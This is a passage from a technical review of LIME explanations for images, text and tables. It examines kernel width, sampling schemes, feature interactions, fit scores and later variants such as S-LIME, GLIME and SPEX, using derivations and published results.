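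Their examples show two ways the outputs can become flat. When hidden segments were filled with the mean colour, most copies of a photograph of an indigo bunting, a small blue bird, kept a high probability because the network could recognise the bird from half of the segments. With a black fill, the outputs spread over the whole range. In other photographs, the output fell almost to zero whenever about half of the picture was missing, so hiding or showing one more segment made no visible difference. A stronger fill would help in the first situation but make the second worse.

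The proposed remedy is stratified sampling. For each copy, the method draws a probability $q$ between 0 and 1 and then shows each segment with that probability. Every possible number of visible segments, from none to all $k$, becomes equally likely. To correct for the change, the method multiplies the kernel weight of a copy with $i$ visible segments by

$$\mathrm{adj}(i) = \frac{(k+1)\binom{k}{i}}{2^k}$$

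This factor is large for half-hidden images and tiny for nearly complete ones.

Rashid and colleagues tested the method on 150 ImageNet photographs, again with 50 to 200 segments, 1,000 copies and ten runs per setting. Under ordinary sampling, some photographs had low range coverage and nearly uniform coefficients. Stratified sampling widened the range, made the coefficients more varied and raised the average fit score. In the hyena photograph, it also highlighted roughly the same spot regardless of the number of segments. Where ordinary sampling already produced varied outputs, both methods gave similar explanations.

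The diagnosis is more convincing than the remedy. The correction factor restores the proportions of the original sampling, so with enough copies both methods would arrive at the same coefficients. Range coverage is bound to improve because it counts the added near-complete and near-empty images in full, even though the correction gives them almost no weight in the fit. The correction also reduces the effective sample size. By a standard formula for unequal weights, 1,000 stratified copies of an image with 200 segments carry about as much information as 125 equally weighted copies, which is fewer than the 200 coefficients the surrogate has to estimate. Random noise could then raise both the fit score and the variation among coefficients. The stable spot in the hyena photograph is evidence against noise as the whole explanation, but a fit score on new copies would be a better test.

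Rashid and colleagues took the idea from the Shapley value, a measure from game theory that divides a result among contributors by averaging what each adds to every possible group of the others. Applied to images, the idea gives the most weight to individual copies with nearly all or nearly none of the segments visible, which fair coin flips almost never produce. Giving every number of visible segments the same total weight, without the correction factor, would change what LIME estimates. Rashid and colleagues mention this possibility but did not test it.

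### Coefficients that change with the kernel width

A narrower kernel puts more weight on the copies nearest the original, which can change the sign of a coefficient. In an example from Mardaoui and Garreau, the coefficient of the word "came" was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. Garreau and von Luxburg found similar reversals for a model trained on a table of wine measurements.

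For the text "not good", the coefficient of "good" was +0.1 when the four copies had equal weights. If the copies remain equally common but receive the text kernel's default weights, the empty text has almost no weight, and the line passes through the other three copies. The coefficient then becomes −0.2, the effect of "good" when "not" is present. It is negative for kernel widths below about 0.66 and positive above that. Both signs are calculated correctly. The coefficient measures the effect of deleting "good" from this text when the kernel is narrow, and the average effect over all four copies when it is wide.

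Kopper's *LIME and Neighborhood* shows the same dependence in simulated tables. In one, a random forest had learned a wave-shaped relation between a column and the outcome. At one point on the curve, the best local line had a slope of −4.5, which LIME recovered with a kernel width of 0.08. With a width of 2, the average slope was +0.64 because the line followed the general trend over the whole table.

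In another of Kopper's simulations, with three columns, the slope for the first column was 5 up to a certain value and 0 beyond it. LIME recovered the correct local slope only for widths between about 0.1 and 0.7. At smaller widths the coefficients varied wildly over 100 runs, and at larger widths LIME returned an average of the two slopes. Kopper gives the R package's default width as the square root of the number of columns, which is about 1.7 here and too wide. When the model was a straight line everywhere, any width that was not too small worked. This fits Garreau and von Luxburg's finding that the coefficients of a linear model do not depend on the width, even with binned columns.

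Researchers disagree about whether the default width for tables is sensible. Garreau and von Luxburg find it satisfactory because it avoids the narrow widths at which coefficients are erratic. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, object that a width above 1 "cannot be regarded as truly local". The arithmetic for ten columns supports their objection. Under the default settings, an explanation of a table row compares being in the row's own bins with being anywhere else in the data, and gives barely more weight to rows similar to the one explained.

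### When the weights vanish

Another problem with a very narrow kernel is that it shrinks the coefficients too much, because the ridge penalty keeps its fixed strength of 1 even when the copies have tiny weights. Suppose there are 1,000 copies and one feature that is on in half of them. With full weights, the penalty shrinks the feature's coefficient by 0.4%. If every copy weighs only 0.001, the penalty shrinks it by 80%.

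In *S-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) observed the extreme case with a random forest trained on wine data, with binning switched off. At a kernel width of 0.1, nearly all the weight lay on the original row and every coefficient was zero, so the surrogate returned a constant. Changing the width from 0.75 to 100 also changed the columns' importance ranking. They give 0.75 as the package's default, but the formula in the code gives 2.7 for this table's 13 columns.

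Garreau and von Luxburg state that the coefficients approach zero as the kernel width approaches zero. This cannot be true in general for regression without a penalty, because their formula for linear models does not depend on the width. The ridge penalty causes the zeros that appear in practice.

Tan, Tian and Li (2023) argue in *GLIME* that vanishing weights also explain why LIME's image explanations change from run to run. They weight each sample by $\exp(-h/\sigma^2)$, where $h$ is the number of hidden segments and $\sigma$ is the kernel width. At a width of 0.25, an image with one hidden segment has a weight of about $10^{-7}$, and one with 10 of its 20 segments hidden, about $10^{-70}$. The regularisation penalty then dominates the fit, and the coefficients are close to zero.

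This argument depends on the distance measure. Kopper notes that the 2016 paper on LIME recommended Euclidean distance for images, whose square is the number of hidden segments. With the cosine distance that Rashid and colleagues give as LIME's default, a half-hidden image gets a weight of at least 0.25, and the penalty shrinks a coefficient fitted on 1,000 copies by only 1 to 2%. The GLIME analysis therefore does not explain instability under the cosine kernel at its default width, but it does apply to software that uses Euclidean distance. DEEL-AI, whose version of LIME uses Euclidean distance by default, warns in its documentation that the kernel width must grow with the size of the input or all weights will be close to 0.

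Tan and colleagues tested their account on 100 ImageNet photographs. For each one, they compared the 20 most important segments across ten random seeds using the Jaccard index, which is the number of segments two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. At a kernel width of 0.25, LIME scored only about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 copies, and its fit score was close to zero. Removing the kernel weights made the explanations much more stable when the kernel was narrow, but removing the penalty helped only a little. This suggests that the tiny weights cause most of the instability, even without a penalty, because they leave too few copies with any influence on the fit.

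Their solution is to build the weights into the sampling. In the version closest to LIME, each segment stays visible with probability $1/(1+e^{-1/\sigma^2})$, and every copy has equal weight. This is meant to give the same coefficients from far fewer copies, and the paper reports stable explanations with 200 to 400. At a width $\sigma$ of 0.25, however, the probability is 0.9999999. In 2,048 copies of an image with 50 segments, the chance that any segment is ever hidden is only about 1%. Identical copies give no information about any segment, although a ranking of the tied coefficients could look perfectly stable across seeds. The paper's results at larger widths are better evidence for the method because the formula does hide segments there, about 27% of them at a width of 1.

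Another version adds random noise to the image instead of hiding segments. Its explanations therefore describe how the classifier responds to slight changes in the input, not to the removal of a segment. Ten participants rated how well explanations of correct predictions agreed with their intuition, giving GLIME an average of 3.37 out of 5 and LIME 2.96. For wrong predictions, they rated how well the explanations helped them understand the error, and the averages were 3.42 for GLIME and 2.33 for LIME. These ratings measure how plausible or helpful an explanation seems, and an explanation can seem plausible without matching the classifier's behaviour.

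### Sampling nearby instead of weighting

Gaudel and colleagues' S-LIME also draws its copies near the original, and it allows features to be partly on. For an image, a segment can fade towards black by up to a chosen amount, and for a table, the method adds a small random change to each value. As the neighbourhood shrinks, the coefficients approach the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with each feature at the original input. They therefore no longer shrink to zero unless the gradient is zero. The method has no equivalent for text, because a word cannot be partly present in a sentence.

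Gaudel and colleagues compared the average fit scores of the two methods, each at its best width. The results below are for photographs (CIFAR-10), handwritten digits (MNIST), medical records (Diabetes) and criminal-justice records (Compas).

| Data | Black-box model | LIME | S-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AlexNet, a neural network | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16, a neural network | 0.50 | 0.69 |
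| MNIST | AlexNet | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| MNIST | VGG16 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Diabetes | Small neural network | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Diabetes | Random forest | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Compas | Logistic regression | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| Compas | Small neural network | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| Compas | Random forest | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The gains are large for most of the models whose output changes smoothly, but small or absent for random forests. The output of a decision tree, and so of a random forest, is constant within regions and jumps at their borders. The forest's gradient is usually zero very close to the original, so S-LIME also returns zeros unless the user widens the neighbourhood.

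Each method is scored on its own neighbourhood, so part of the gain may come from choosing a region where the model is easier to fit. A separate test supports the improvement, at least for simple models. The columns that a logistic regression uses are known, so Gaudel and colleagues could check the explanations against them. On the Compas data, LIME found 52% of these columns on average and S-LIME found all of them.

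### Fit against stability

A user who keeps LIME's sampling still has to choose a width. Shrestha and colleagues compared the surrogate's predictions with the black-box model's on 50,000 new samples near the explained row. For a random forest on wine data, the surrogate's typical error was 0.04 at a width of 0.1, 0.38 at the default width and 0.55 at a width of 4. A small error at a narrow width does not guarantee a useful explanation, because a constant prediction also has a small error where the model's output hardly changes.

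At the default width, the surrogate's error for naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, was 0.65. This is worse than always guessing a probability of 0.5, which can never be off by more than 0.5. A likely reason is that LIME fitted the line to copies spread over the whole range of the training data, while the test copies came from a region around one row.

Narrow kernels also make explanations less stable. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that the coefficients for a text converge as the number of copies grows, but the number their theorem requires includes the factor $e^{10/\nu^2}$, which is about $10^{69}$ at the default width. The theorem gives a sufficient number, and LIME needs far fewer copies in practice, but the formula shows how quickly the guarantee weakens as the kernel narrows.

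Kopper advises using the smallest width at which repeated runs still give similar coefficients. OptiLIME, a method for tabular data by Visani and colleagues (2020), also balances fit against stability. According to Gaudel and colleagues, Visani's team found that explanations become less stable as the width falls, so OptiLIME measures the fit score and instability at different widths to find the best compromise for each row.

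Choosing a separate kernel width for each input makes sense when the model is complex. In Gaudel and colleagues' tests of S-LIME on a deep network that classified measurements over time, the best widths for three inputs were 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02. For a simpler logistic regression, the same widths suited all three. But a low fit score does not always mean the width is wrong. Narrowing the kernel cannot recover differences within a bin when columns are binned, and it cannot create nearly complete copies of an image with 100 segments.

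### Copies unlike the training data

Each sampling scheme also sends the black-box model off-distribution inputs, which are unlike anything it was trained on. The model's outputs for these inputs affect the linear fit's coefficients just as other outputs do, even if they reveal little about how the model treats real inputs.

In text, the copies LIME makes by deleting words are broken sentences. A neural network trained on complete sentences may respond unpredictably to the leftover words. A classifier that only counts words does not depend on grammar, but the length of the text can still matter. Mardaoui and Garreau point out that the default TF-IDF encoding rescales every text's vector to the same length. If all the words are equally rare and occur once, each has a weight of 0.25 in a text of 16 words but 0.5 after LIME has deleted 12 of them. The remaining words then have a larger effect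 than they had in the original. The kernel limits the influence of such copies by giving one that has lost 75% of its words a weight of only 0.14 in the linear fit.

In almost every perturbed copy of an image, fills replace about half of the segments. If the classifier's output falls, the replaced segments may have contained important evidence, or the fills themselves may have disturbed the classifier, and it is impossible to tell which from the outputs alone. Narrowing the kernel does not help much, because almost no copies have only a few segments replaced.

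In tables, individual values can look normal while their combination is impossible. LIME draws each column independently, so even a strong correlation in the training data is absent from the copies, as Garreau and von Luxburg note. A copy may describe a 22-year-old with 30 years of work experience. Suppose two columns are so closely related that rows always fall in the same quartile of both. The training data then occupy 4 of the 16 quartile combinations. LIME draws all 16 equally often, so 75% of its copies have combinations that do not occur in the data. With three such columns, the share rises to 94%. The default weights do little to exclude these rows, because even a row with every column changed has a weight of 0.41.

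The task list in LIME's code repository, by Ribeiro (2016), included better sampling for tables, with conditional sampling as one option. This would choose each value based on the others, so that a young person would get a plausible amount of work experience. But independent draws let the surrogate separate the effect of age from that of experience. If the two always change together, their on/off features are nearly identical, and the surrogate cannot reliably divide the effect between them.

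## When a straight line can match the model

Even if the on/off features lose no information and LIME draws plenty of copies, the surrogate has only one coefficient per feature. Whether that is enough depends on how the black-box model's output changes when several features switch on or off together.

### Additive behaviour, interactions and saturation

A model is additive in the on/off features if switching a feature on changes the output by the same amount whatever the other features are:

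$$f = b_0 + b_1 z_1 + b_2 z_2 + \dots + b_d z_d$$

The sum over the words of "great cast, slow plot" was additive in this sense. So is a credit scorecard with yes-or-no columns that adds 0.3 for a permanent job and 0.2 for owning a home. A line fits such models exactly, apart from slight shrinkage from the ridge penalty, under any sampling scheme and any kernel width, because no other line can fit better than one with zero error, however the samples are weighted.

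Interactions break this pattern. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, a method for finding interactions in long inputs, use the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". A sentiment classifier scores it as positive, but the score turns negative when a mask token replaces "never". "Fails" is therefore positive only when "never" is present. Methods that give each word a single number give both words positive scores, which hides this dependence.

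Saturation is an interaction between features that supply the same evidence. Once some of them are on, the output is near its limit and the others add little. In an example from Kang and colleagues, LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures, described a photograph as a dog playing with a basketball. Different parts of the dog interacted negatively, meaning together they contributed less than the sum of their separate effects. The dog and the ball interacted positively, since the description needs both.

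A classifier's probabilities can saturate even when its log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, are additive. Suppose the log-odds start at −2 and rise by 4 for each of three visible segments. The probabilities are then 0.12 with no segment visible, 0.88 with one, 0.998 with two and almost 1 with all three. If LIME shows each segment with probability 1/2 and gives all copies the same weight, a line fitted to the probabilities has a fit score of 0.60, while a line fitted to the log-odds has a score of 1.

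Fitting log-odds thus removes one source of misfit without changing the features. ContextCite (Cohen-Wang et al., 2024) fits log-odds with a sparse linear surrogate to trace a language model's answer to parts of its context. However, log-odds exaggerate differences between probabilities near 0 and 1. A rise from 0.999 to 0.9999 counts about as much as one from 0.5 to 0.91, so the surrogate's coefficients may reflect changes that few users care about.

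### A rule that needs several features at once

How much an interaction worsens the linear fit depends on the sampling scheme. As a simple example, let the black-box model output 1 if $k$ particular features are all on, and 0 otherwise. For text, the rule might require $k$ words; for an image, $k$ visible segments; for a table, $k$ values in the same bins as in the explained row. The formulas below are derived for this rule, assuming that the kernel is wide enough to give all copies equal weight and that the input has many other features.

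Let $c$ be the number of the $k$ relevant features that are on in a given copy. By symmetry, the surrogate gives each of them the same coefficient. The irrelevant features get coefficients of zero, exactly for images and tables and approximately for long texts. The surrogate is therefore a line in $c$, and its fit score is the squared correlation between $c$ and the output. If $p$ is the probability that all $k$ features are on, and $c$ has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then the covariance of $c$ with the output is $p(k-\mu)$ and the variance of the output is $p(1-p)$. This gives

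$$R^2 = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{(k-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

For images, LIME flips a fair coin for each segment, so $p = 2^{-k}$, $\mu = k/2$ and $\sigma^2 = k/4$. For text, LIME chooses the number of deleted words uniformly, which makes every value of $c$ from 0 to $k$ about equally likely in a long text. Then $p = 1/(k+1)$, $\mu = k/2$ and $\sigma^2 = k(k+2)/12$. For tables with four bins, each value stays in its bin with probability 1/4, so $p = 4^{-k}$, $\mu = k/4$ and $\sigma^2 = 3k/16$. Substituting these values gives

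$$R^2_{\text{image}} = \frac{k}{2^k-1}, \qquad R^2_{\text{text}} = \frac{3}{k+2}, \qquad R^2_{\text{table}} = \frac{3k}{4^k-1}$$

The last two columns of the table below also cover the opposite rule, the extreme case of saturation, where any one of the $k$ features is enough for an output of 1. The two rules have the same score for images and text because coin flips are symmetric between "on" and "off", and the text scheme very nearly is too.

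| Relevant features $k$ | Images, either rule | Text, either rule | Tables, all needed | Tables, any one enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.015 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.00003 | 0.20 |

With two image segments, the four equally likely copies have outputs of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The best line has an intercept of −0.25 and two coefficients of 0.5, so it predicts 0.75, 0.25, 0.25 and −0.25. Each prediction is off by 0.25. The squared errors sum to 0.25 and the total squared variation is 0.75, so the score is 1 − 0.25/0.75 = 2/3.

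For text, published theory provides a check. The slope of the line in $c$ is $p(k-\mu)/\sigma^2$, which comes to

$$\beta = \frac{6}{(k+1)(k+2)}$$

for each relevant word. Mardaoui and Garreau give an exact but longer formula for the coefficients of such a rule in terms of the kernel width and the number of distinct words. When both are large, their formula reduces to the same value for relevant words and to zero for the rest. Their formula also shows how good the approximation is for shorter texts. With 30 distinct words and equal weights, the exact fit score is 0.74 for two required words and 0.39 for five, compared with 0.75 and 0.43 in the table.

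The same rule scores differently because the sampling schemes differ in how often they turn on every feature it requires. With five required features, all five are on in one copy out of 6 for text, one out of 32 for images and one out of 1,024 for tables. The surrogate rises in five equal steps as features are turned on, whereas the model's output stays at 0 for four steps and jumps at the fifth. Under coin flips, most copies have two or three of the features on, where the output is flat, and copies with all five are too rare to affect the line's slope much. Under text sampling, words tend to be kept or removed together, so copies with all five words or none are as common as copies with any number in between.

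The error at the original input also grows. With five required features, the model returns 1 for the original, but the surrogate predicts 0.52 for text and 0.19 for an image.

Whether text or tables fit better depends on the rule. If a rule needs all five features, text has by far the highest score, but if any one of the five is enough, tables score higher than text. Most copies of a table row have most of their values outside the original bins, so many rows in the neighbourhood have only one relevant feature on, and each such feature makes a visible difference.

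LIME's default kernel changes some of these scores. In a long text, it gives more weight to copies with few deletions, which raises the score from 0.75 to 0.81 when two words are both required and from 0.43 to 0.52 when five are. It lowers the score from 0.75 to 0.59 when either of two words is enough, because a lightly edited text almost always retains one of them. The kernel has hardly any effect for images with many segments, and for a table with ten columns it raises the score for two required values only from 0.40 to 0.42.

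### Linear classifiers and small trees on text

The simplest realistic text classifier multiplies each word's TF-IDF value by a weight and adds up the results. It is linear in the TF-IDF values but not quite additive in the on/off features, since deleting words rescales the values of those that remain. Mardaoui and Garreau found that LIME nevertheless gives sensible coefficients. For a wide kernel and a text in which no single word dominates, they derive

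$$\beta_j \approx 1.36\,\lambda_j\,\phi_j$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the classifier's weight for word $j$ and $\phi_j$ is the word's TF-IDF value in the original text. A word is thus important if the classifier gives it a large weight and it is also prominent in this text. Because the factor is the same for all words, it doesn't affect their ranking.

The factor exceeds 1 because rescaling multiplies a surviving word's TF-IDF value by about 1.22 on average. If a second given word also survives, this average falls to about 1.15, because fewer words are then missing. The regression combines the two averages to give the factor, $3 \times 1.22 - 2 \times 1.15 = 1.36$.

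These averages are approximate because they replace the mean of a curved function with the function of the mean, which Mardaoui and Garreau acknowledge gives values that are too low. For a very long text whose words all have equally small TF-IDF values, the exact averages are 4/3 and 6/5, so the factor for a wide kernel is 1.6. With LIME's default kernel, it falls to about 1.31. The published factor is therefore more accurate for LIME's default settings than for the wide kernel for which it was derived. This may explain why it matched their experiments at the default width so well, which they had found surprising.

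By the same calculation, if the classifier uses only one word of a long text, the rescaling limits the fit score to 0.86 with equal weights and 0.97 with the default weights. A linear text classifier is therefore close to the ideal case for LIME, provided the surrogate fits the classifier's raw score and not a saturated probability.

Decision trees that test for the presence of words are sums of products of on/off features. Mardaoui and Garreau's example returns 1 if a restaurant review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything":

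$$f = z_1 + (1 - z_1)\,z_2\,z_3$$

LIME's coefficients are linear in the model, so the coefficients for a sum of two models are the sums of the coefficients for each. We can therefore expand the tree into $z_1 + z_2 z_3 - z_1 z_2 z_3$ and apply the formula for required words to each term. With a wide kernel and many words, "food" gets 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, while "about" and "everything" each get 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. All other words get coefficients near 0. The fit score is 0.81, and it would be 0.73 if the three features were image segments.

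In 100 runs of LIME at default settings on a review with 35 distinct words, the coefficients were close to the exact predictions for the default kernel. As in the wide-kernel calculation, words near the root of the tree received larger coefficients than words further down. By linearity, the same reasoning applies to random forests. A forest's coefficients are the averages of its trees' coefficients, apart from sampling noise and the small ridge penalty. The fit scores do not average this way, because interactions in different trees may reinforce or cancel one another.

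LIME gives unused table columns a coefficient of zero, but Mardaoui and Garreau could not prove that it does the same for every word the model ignores. The finite-text formula shows why this is not true in general. For a rule that needs two words of a 30-word text, each of the other 28 words has a coefficient of about −0.001, which is too small to mislead anyone by itself.

### How segmentation creates interactions in images

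For images, the number of features a rule requires depends partly on LIME's segmentation. *What does LIME really see in images?* analyses a detector that returns 1 if every pixel of a fixed shape is brighter than a threshold. When the shape lies inside one segment, that segment gets a coefficient of 1 and the others get 0. When segment borders cut the shape into $k$ parts and the fill is black, each part gets a coefficient of about $1/2^{k-1}$, which agrees with the slope of the line in $c$ for coin flips. Five runs of LIME on a handwritten digit, each with 1,000 copies, matched these predictions.

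The coefficient halves even if only a sliver of the shape falls into a second segment, and the fit score drops from 1 to 0.67, although neither the picture nor the model has changed. Cutting the shape into five segments lowers the score to 0.16. Finer segments can locate evidence more precisely, but they also turn a condition on one feature into an interaction among several.

The fill colour also affects the fit. Filling a segment with its mean colour does not switch the detector off if that colour is brighter than the threshold. If the shape's original pixels in that segment also pass the threshold, which is a mild condition, the segment drops out of the interaction and gets a coefficient near zero when the kernel is wide.

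A model that is linear in the pixels causes no such trouble. If it multiplies the value of pixel $u$ by $\lambda_u$ and adds up the results, hiding a segment always changes the output by the same amount, and the paper shows that the coefficient of segment $J_j$ is

$$\beta_j = \sum_{u \in J_j} \lambda_u\,(\xi_u - \bar{\xi}_u)$$

where $\xi$ is the original image and $\bar{\xi}$ the replacement image. This holds for every kernel width, and the line fits perfectly. But if $\lambda_u$ is constant within a segment, so that the model responds only to the segment's average brightness, the default mean-colour fill leaves that average unchanged and the coefficient is zero.

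Neural networks are not linear in the pixels, but the formula can serve as an approximation if $\lambda_u$ is replaced by the network's average gradient along a straight path from the replacement image to the original. Adding up the results over each segment gives the segment's total under integrated gradients, an explanation method by Sundararajan and colleagues. A single gradient at the original image would be a poor substitute for the average, since it can be close to zero when the network is confident and its output has saturated.

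Garreau and Mardaoui tested the approximation on 1,000 images per network by comparing its highest-ranked segments with LIME's. The table gives the Jaccard index for the top five and top ten segments. The index is 1 if both lists contain the same segments.

| Images | Network | Layers | Top five | Top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Simple network | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-like | 4 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
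| CIFAR-10 | VGG-like | 8 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-like | 12 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| ImageNet challenge | MobileNetV2 | 88 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| ImageNet challenge | DenseNet121 | 121 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| ImageNet challenge | InceptionV3 | 159 | 0.35 | 0.36 |

Picking five of 60 segments at random would give an index of about 0.05, so a linear approximation still identifies many of the same segments in large networks. The agreement falls as the networks grow deeper, as expected if deeper networks are less linear. But the comparison does not measure linearity directly. The two methods can agree on the leading segments while both describe the network poorly, and the paper reports that the coefficients differed considerably. The link does not hold for random forests, because their gradient is zero almost everywhere and so are their integrated gradients.

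### Slopes and splits in tables

Garreau and von Luxburg's proportionality result applies to models that are linear in the columns of a table. Such a model has no interactions, so any error in the linear fit comes from the encoding. With trees, interactions and the information lost in encoding can together produce a large coefficient for a column that has no effect on the prediction for the explained row.

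A tree might output 1 if two columns are both above their medians and 0 otherwise. If the explained row is in the second quartile of column 1 and the third quartile of column 2, the output is 0 because column 1 is too low, and changing column 2 alone cannot alter that.

With LIME's default bins and independent draws, the average output over the neighbourhood is 0.25. It is 0 among the copies that share the row's bin in column 1, and 0.5 among those that share its bin in column 2. Garreau and von Luxburg's formula for a wide kernel multiplies the difference from the overall average by 4/3, so the coefficients are

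$$\beta_1 = \tfrac43(0 - 0.25) = -\tfrac13, \qquad \beta_2 = \tfrac43(0.5 - 0.25) = +\tfrac13$$

The explanation shows the two columns as equally important. This is correct across the neighbourhood, where a high value in column 2 helps whenever column 1 is also high, but misleading for the row itself. A user who wants to change the outcome can see from the positive coefficient that column 2 is already favourable, but not that it makes no difference until column 1 rises.

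Copies with the same on/off features can have different outputs, so no surrogate on these features can exceed a fit score of 0.26. The linear surrogate reaches 0.22. The interaction causes the misleading coefficient but accounts for only 0.04 of the missing fit, so a user with this tree would gain more from bins that follow its splits than from adding an interaction term.

### Measured interactions in language models

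Language models are a harder test than small trees, because they read words in context and nobody knows in advance which words interact. Two methods from overlapping teams at Berkeley estimate the interactions directly. Kang and colleagues write the output as a sum of terms, one for each group $T$ of features:

$$f(z) = \sum_{T} F(T)\,(-1)^{\sum_{j \in T} z_j}$$

This is a Fourier transform for functions of zeros and ones. The coefficient $F(T)$ measures how much the features in $T$ matter as a group, beyond what smaller groups explain. When each feature is on with probability 1/2, the terms are uncorrelated, so each group contributes $F(T)^2$ to the variation of the output. It follows that the best possible line has a fit score of

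$$R^2_{\text{line}} = \frac{\sum_j F(\{j\})^2}{\sum_{T \neq \varnothing} F(T)^2}$$

A linear surrogate can reproduce only the variation that comes from single features, not from interactions. For the rule that needs $k$ segments, all $2^k - 1$ non-empty groups of relevant features contribute equally to the variation, and $k$ of these groups are single features. The share that the surrogate can reproduce is therefore $k/(2^k-1)$ again.

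An input with 100 words has about $10^{30}$ groups, far too many to estimate one by one. SPEX relies on nearly all of them being negligible. It uses error-correcting codes from telecommunications to choose which words to mask, so that the pattern of outputs shows which groups matter. Kang and colleagues applied it to film reviews of 8 to about 2,000 words, and to two sets of questions about longer passages. For each input, they compared the surrogate's predictions with the model's outputs on 10,000 new random masks, a test that LIME's own fit score doesn't include.

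For long inputs, the surrogates with interactions reproduced the outputs up to 20% better than methods with one number per feature. In the HotpotQA question set, the features were sentences, and people had marked at most three sentences as necessary for each answer. If a model's output required three sentences together, a linear fit would score 3/7, or 0.43, under these random masks. In an example with 128 sentences, SPEX ranked the three marked sentences as the most important group of three.

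The method needs many queries, about 20,000 for 100 features. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced this roughly tenfold by using another regularity. When a large group of features mattered to the model, the smaller groups inside it usually mattered too. They tested this on 20 inputs each from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. For every important group, they removed one feature at a time and checked whether the remaining group was also among the important ones. On average, more than 80% of the remaining groups were.

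The procedure queries the model on random masks and fits gradient-boosted trees (a sum of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it) to the outputs. It then extracts the Fourier coefficients from the trees and keeps only the largest. Small trees suit the nested pattern because they build an interaction by splitting first on one feature and then on another. In simulations with interactions that lacked this pattern, the trees did worse.

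Butler and colleagues compared the result with Lasso, a linear surrogate without interactions, on four tasks:

| Task | Features | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 256 to 512 words | DistilBERT |
| HotpotQA | 64 to 128 sentences | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| DROP, questions about paragraphs | 256 to 512 words | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
| MS-COCO, captioned photographs | 60 to 85 patches and words | CLIP |

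Averaged over the tasks, the surrogates with interactions were about 15 to 25% more faithful, depending on the number of queries. As the number of masks rose, Lasso levelled off while ProxySPEX continued to improve. The largest setting used about 16,000 masks for a 256-word review, more than three times LIME's default for text. Lasso would have kept improving if it had only been short of data, so the plateau suggests that some of the variation can't be captured by a linear function of single features.

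Saturating probabilities cannot explain the plateau on the film reviews, because both teams fitted their surrogates to the logit, the network's raw score before conversion into a probability. Saturation would add to the misfit if a surrogate were fitted to a confident classifier's probabilities instead.

It is less clear how far these results carry over to LIME's text explanations. Both methods mask each word with probability 1/2, as LIME does with image segments, and replace words with a token instead of deleting them. With that probability, nearly every copy of a 300-word review has 44% to 56% of its words masked. A line fits LIME's text neighbourhoods better when a rule needs several words at once, so LIME's own fit scores could be higher than Lasso's in these tests for such rules, but lower when words are redundant.

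Accounting for interactions also changes which features a method selects. When Butler and colleagues masked the features that each method considered most influential, those chosen by ProxySPEX changed the output over 20% more than those chosen by methods without interactions. Kang and colleagues, for example, told GPT-4o mini that a runaway trolley was heading away from five people and asked whether it was true or false that one should not pull the lever. The model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP, which gives each word its Shapley value, attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

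The closer fit makes the explanation harder to read. About 200 Fourier coefficients were enough to preserve the fit of the boosted trees on the film reviews and the captioned photographs. A full linear surrogate would have more coefficients for the reviews, one per word, but each Fourier coefficient may refer to several words at once. Both teams name this difficulty as a limitation of their methods.

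## What a low fit score does and does not show

A fit score of 0.43 means the coefficients leave 57% of the weighted variation of the black-box outputs in this neighbourhood unexplained. The typical error on the probability scale is the standard deviation of the outputs multiplied by $\sqrt{1-R^2}$. If the outputs have a standard deviation of 0.37, the surrogate is typically off by 0.28.

A low fit score does not identify its cause. *On the Art and Science of Machine Learning Explanations* (2018) treats poor fit as informative in itself, often a sign of extreme non-linearity or complex interactions, and suggests replacing the linear surrogate with a decision tree or a neural network. Several other things also lower the score, and some are simpler to fix.

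### Finding the cause

The checks in this table reuse the copies and outputs that LIME already has, so they need no new queries to the black-box model.

| Cause | Check | Where it is typical |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions | Add products of pairs of features | All data types; in images, segmentation can create them |
| Binning | Refit on the raw values | Tables |
| Flat response | Look at the spread of the outputs | Images with many segments, very short texts |
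| Too few features kept | Refit with all features | Long texts, tables with many columns |
| Neighbourhood too wide | Refit with smaller kernel widths | Tables without bins |

A pair term is the product of two on/off features, so it is 1 only when both are on. Adding one for "not good" raises the fit score from 0.74 to 1. Pair terms cannot fully reproduce a rule that needs five features at once, but they raise the score from 0.43 to 0.79 for a long text and from 0.16 to 0.48 for an image. Ten columns have only 45 pairs, but 50 segments have 1,225, more than the 1,000 copies LIME makes of an image. A regression with more terms than copies can fit almost anything, so it is safer to add pairs only among the ten or so features with the largest coefficients.

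This check misses some interactions. The tutorial for eli5's *TextExplainer*, a Python version of LIME for text, includes an artificial classifier that labels a post medical if it contains "medication" or has an odd number of characters. Deleting any word with an odd number of letters changes whether the length is odd, so no pair of words predicts whether it is. The surrogate gave weight to "medication" but agreed with the classifier on only 79% of held-out copies. Adding a feature for odd length raised agreement to 100%. That feature was easy to choose because the rule was written for the tutorial, but users who don't know their classifier's rule would have to guess which feature to add.

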